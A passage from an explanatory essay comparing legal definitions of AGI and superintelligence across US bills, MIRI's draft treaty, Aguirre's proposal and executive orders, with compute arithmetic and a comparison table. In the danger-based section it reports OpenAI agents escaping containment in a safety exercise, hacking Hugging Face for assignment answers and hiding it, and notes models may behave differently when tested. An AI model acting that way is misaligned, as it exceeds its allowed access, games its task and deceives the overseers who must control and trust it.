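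The wording about human performance resembles that of the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, but "most" has become "a broad range", and the definition doesn't require autonomy or self-modification. Leading chatbots already match ordinary people at translation, summarising, programming, exam questions and many other tasks. Sanders and Casar presumably don't intend to imprison people for developing these chatbots, but a court would start from the bill's wording. Under the summary, a company that broke the ban would face a "corporate death penalty" and a person up to 20 years in prison. A new cabinet-level agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Sanders had not yet released the full text when Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) covered the announcement, so the final definition may be narrower.

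President Trump has since given the word an even wider meaning. On 29 September he signed an order that replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Agencies must use the new term in letters, reports and websites, according to the law firm Wiley Rein in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*. Under the order, the term covers everything that federal law already defines as AI, meaning a machine-based system, such as a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set.

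The order leaves existing laws, regulations and contracts unchanged. But Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a legal definition. The proposal was therefore due by 28 November. If Congress adopted a definition that broad and also passed the Sanders–Casar ban, federal law would use nearly identical terms for a whole industry and a serious crime.

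### Limits on computing power

Computing power, or compute, is the number of basic arithmetic operations a computer carries out while training a model. For a language model, a common estimate is

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens,

where the parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and the tokens are those in the training data. A model with a trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^25 operations, just below the Hawley–Blumenthal threshold. With 17 trillion tokens it would be slightly above.

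This is the only criterion in these texts that an inspector can apply before the system exists. An AI company knows how many chips it has, how fast they are and how long it plans to run them. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second. At 40 percent of full speed, 100,000 of them reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days.

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025), defines superintelligence as an AI with enough superhuman cognitive ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so the treaty limits compute instead. Member countries would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, ban further training of existing models above 10^23, and monitor many smaller runs. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would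 have to be in a facility that inspectors can monitor.

The two kinds of limit support each other. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations, so a small hidden cluster couldn't quickly train a forbidden model. The training limit is very low by current standards. GPT-3, from 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train and would be legal. Outside estimates for GPT-4, from 2023, are around 2 × 10^25, or 20 times the limit. The draft would keep safe existing AI applications available, but hardly any general-purpose model from the past three years would be legal to train.

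MIRI chose such a low limit because compute is only loosely related to ability. A 2024 study by Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a model that took 10^26 operations with 1.25 × 10^25 two years later. A developer can also pass on much of a large model's ability by training a small model on its answers, which takes a fraction of the compute. A fixed threshold therefore allows more capable models every year. To address this, the draft also bans research that would make superintelligence easier to reach, and lets the treaty's technical body revise the limits. Bans on research are far harder to verify than chip counts, because researchers can develop ideas without a data centre.

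Training thresholds also don't count the computing a model does when it runs. Running a language model takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token. OpenAI's agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on the Navier–Stokes problem. If their model had a trillion parameters, they used about 2.6 × 10^23 operations to produce one of the year's most famous proofs. That is roughly 1/400 of the Hawley–Blumenthal threshold, so this work would have added little even if the threshold had counted it.

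The European Union's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can add a model below the number. In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reports. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares them. California's law defines a frontier model by the same 10^26 operations as the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. Treating the number as a presumption, as the EU does, seems the better choice, because it settles ordinary cases quickly and allows wrong answers to be corrected.

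### Aguirre's combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposed a different kind of line in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He reads AGI as "autonomous general intelligence" and argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system with only one or two of these can still be a very useful tool. AlphaFold, for example, is highly intelligent at one task but pursues no goals by itself, and a self-driving car acts autonomously but only on roads. A system with all three could do what a skilled employee does, including work its owner never planned for, and could replace people or escape their control.

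The rules would get stricter the more of the three properties a system is strong in. Developers of systems strong in all three would face strict liability, meaning they would have to pay for harm even if they had taken every reasonable precaution. A developer could avoid strict liability by showing that its system is weak in at least one property. Aguirre would also set hard caps of 10^27 operations for training a system and 10^20 operations per second for running it, and would lift them only by international agreement.

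The scheme has two advantages over a ban on "superintelligence". It gives companies a reason to build useful systems that lack one of the properties, such as a brilliant mathematical assistant that takes no action without approval. It also puts the burden of proof on the company, which knows its system best and can limit it deliberately. The company has to show only one convincing weakness, whereas a prosecutor would need evidence from hundreds of fields to prove that a system can do most of what people do.

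But someone has to decide how much autonomy, generality or intelligence counts as "high", and all three can change after release. Anyone can turn a chatbot into an agent by connecting it to a program that keeps prompting it and lets it use a computer. A developer may sell a low-autonomy system in good faith, and a customer could increase its autonomy in an afternoon.

Aguirre's cap on running speed improves on training limits because it counts the work of agents, but he set it very high. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents averaged about 410,000 tokens a second over 88 hours. For a model with a trillion parameters, that is roughly 8 × 10^17 operations a second, less than 1 percent of the cap.

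### Proposals based on danger

In December 2026 Congress had three major proposals on advanced AI, known as FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. As it describes them, no duty depends on whether a model is AGI or a superintelligence.

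The stated purpose of the original *FRONTIER Act*, from July, was federal oversight of "frontier artificial intelligence". It gave developers duties that varied with their size and centred on catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The *Section-by-Section Summary* of an earlier draft lists catastrophic risk, critical safety incident and frontier model among the defined terms. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version is the least prescriptive of the three current proposals and sets no binding federal safety standards.

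Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. In his announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, Schiff describes the bill's target as "the most advanced--and most dangerous" AI development. Advanced models are not necessarily the dangerous ones, so a regulator would have to decide whether to license models based on their general ability or on what they could do in the wrong hands.

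The SAFE AI Act comes from two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. Jacobs's office announced civil penalties for violations and emergency powers to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Hashim and colleagues consider the act the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models even before internal use, and developers would be liable when their models' unintended actions harm others. Most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start, which Hashim and colleagues call its biggest problem.

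The SAFE AI draft would also let the government limit how fast a developer's models improve and require human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the government could in effect ban fully automated AI research. These powers address Yudkowsky's worry that AI will build better AI, and no one would have to decide whether a system is already superintelligent. But to limit the rate of improvement, the government would need a way to measure it, and tests can disagree. The best scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose much faster than those on the Remote Labor Index, so a regulator using the first test might have ordered a halt when a regulator using the second saw no reason to. The draft also allows limits on the inputs to AI development, and one of these, computing power, would be easier to measure.

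Tests for dangerous abilities are narrower than tests for general intelligence. An evaluator can have a model try to break into a well-defended computer network in a closed environment and record the result. The test works equally well for narrow and general systems, whatever else they can do. A model can also be dangerous without being superintelligent. Axios recounts an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment, and tried to hide what they were doing.

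But evaluators can only test for dangers that someone has thought of, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. A list of dangers also needs cut-offs, and other recent proposals set them in quite different ways:

- Anthropic drafted a bill that would block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).
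- Under a presidential order from June, the National Security Agency decides what counts as a frontier model by means of a secret benchmark. Heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* reports that developers may ask in advance whether a model is likely to qualify.
- *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) calls for a published scale of hazard levels, modelled on those for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens. Each level would come with its own safeguards.

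The billion-dollar limit is hard to apply exactly because it requires predicting both how much harm a model might cause and how likely that harm is. A model with a 1 percent chance of causing $200 billion in damage has an expected damage of $2 billion, which exceeds the limit, even though there is a 99 percent chance that it causes none. Developers can't train their models to do well or badly on a secret benchmark, but they also can't check the government's result or challenge it properly. The graded scale has the most to recommend it, because an error of one level means somewhat too many or too few safeguards, whereas an error about a single line makes the difference between no rules and a ban.

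### The same system under each text

A hypothetical general-purpose language model helped a mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis but completes only 41 percent of freelance projects. Its training took 3 × 10^26 operations, an invented figure that is plausible for a leading model.

| Text | What decides | Does it cover this system? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI–Microsoft terms of 2023 | Ability to earn about $100 billion | Theorems and freelance scores don't settle it |
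| OpenAI's charter | Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | No, it fails most of the projects |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks | No |
| Hawley–Blumenthal, duties | More than 10^26 training operations | Yes |
| Hawley–Blumenthal, superintelligence | Autonomy, human-level ability at most tasks and a threat to control | Doubtful |
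| Sanders–Casar | Human-level ability across a broad range of tasks, or ability to disempower humanity | Probably |
| MIRI's draft treaty | More than 10^24 training operations | Yes, nobody could train it |
| Aguirre | High autonomy, generality and intelligence; cap of 10^27 | Probably liable, not banned |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR, SAFE AI | Advanced models and the danger they pose | Probably evaluated, blocked only if dangerous |
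| Anthropic's draft | Threat of $1 billion in damage or more than 50 casualties | Only if tests or other evidence show such a threat |
| Trump's order | Any AI | Yes |

The theorem alone is not enough to settle any of these cases. It is good evidence of intelligence in Aguirre's sense and could help show human-level ability in one domain, but the two bills that refer to human performance require evidence from many other domains.

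Lawyers would argue longest over the Hawley–Blumenthal definition, because it doesn't specify which humans the AI must match. A government lawyer could compare the system with one ordinary adult, who would probably complete far fewer than 41 percent of projects in 23 trades. The company's lawyer could compare it with the professionals who normally do each job, who outperform it most of the time. Both readings fit the phrase "human cognitive performance".

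They could also argue about how to count tasks. Suppose a government expert lists 80 tasks, 30 in mathematics and programming and 50 in other fields. The system matches humans on all 30 technical tasks and 20 of the others, which is 50 of 80, or 63 percent, and so "most". If the company's expert combines the 30 technical tasks into 3 broader ones, the same system matches humans on 23 of 53, or 43 percent, which is not "most".

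Even if the government proved that the system's abilities were broad enough, it would still have to prove autonomy and a threat to human control. OpenAI's agents worked on hard problems for days, which supports the claim that systems like this one are autonomous. But people still supervise the AI research that Claude leads at Anthropic, which weakens the claim that such a system can "independently" modify itself. Under the Sanders–Casar wording, the government would not have to prove either point and would need to show only "a broad range" of tasks instead of most, so the choice of wording could decide whether a company survives.

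Both bills also cover a system that someone could easily modify to meet the definition. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, got its perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 only with an adapted setup. If new software around a model counts as an easy modification, a company could break the law because of a tool an outsider writes after the model's release.

None of these texts uses a feat as its test. A law could do so by classifying any AI that solves a Millennium Prize problem as a superintelligence, and proof checkers would make the rule easy to apply. But the law would take effect only after the developer had been using the system for weeks. Developers could also avoid the classification by never giving their models famous problems, or by keeping the proof secret. And the law would cover a theorem prover that can't do anything else, although it was meant for machines that could take over the world. A feat may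 still be useful as an alarm, for example as a reason to bring forward an inspection, because a false alarm would then lead only to an early inspection.

### Whether laws should use the labels

The argument for naming superintelligence in law is that superintelligence is what people fear. Compute is only a rough measure of that danger, and a list of dangerous abilities may omit the one that matters most. A company that found a way to train a superintelligence with 10^23 operations would comply with MIRI's limit on new training runs but defeat the limit's purpose, while a ban on superintelligence would still apply. Such a ban would also allow narrow systems like AlphaFold, which a compute limit may block if training them comes to require enough compute.

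Legal terms don't have to be exact, either. Courts have spent more than a century working out case by case what "reasonable care" and "monopoly" mean. An agency with technical staff could work out the meaning of "superintelligence" the same way and publish examples as it goes.

That process works because courts can decide many cases. Companies learn a little more from each one about where the limit is, and a wrong decision about one monopoly doesn't prevent the next from being right. If superintelligence is as dangerous as supporters of a ban believe, there may be no second case. Those supporters need a rule that applies during development, when nobody can yet observe what the finished system can do. Sanders and Casar partly recognise this, since their regulator would monitor AI at every stage and their pause would apply to advanced systems that aren't superintelligent.

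Vagueness is a bigger problem when a law carries criminal penalties. American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids. An engineer couldn't tell from the Sanders–Casar summary whether an existing or planned model matches humans across a broad range of tasks. Much more uncertainty is acceptable in civil duties such as testing and reporting, because a company that reports a harmless model by mistake loses some time and money.

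The label also gives everyone involved a reason to interpret the definition in their own favor. OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration of AGI and Microsoft from a late one. Under a ban, companies that now advertise progress toward superintelligence would argue in court that they hadn't come close. Trump's order shows that a government can also change the word's meaning for its own reasons.

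AGI is an even weaker basis for a prohibition, because by some definitions it may already exist and by others it requires Einstein's abilities. A law that took effect once AGI existed might therefore apply immediately or not for years, depending on which expert's definition the court accepted.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill probably makes the best use of "superintelligence" in law, as a description of what officials should look out for and a reason for Congress to act. Duties and penalties can then depend on compute before a model exists and on tests for dangerous abilities afterward. MIRI's draft does something similar for a country that wants a complete ban. It states the aim as preventing superintelligence and sets a measurable limit far below the level MIRI fears, which would also ban many useful models.

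Any compute threshold needs regular revision. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Secretary of Energy may propose a new definition of an advanced AI system, but it takes effect only after Congress approves it by joint resolution. If the compute needed for a given ability still halves every eight months, then after a two-year delay in Congress, developers could reach that ability with an eighth of the compute while the threshold stayed the same.
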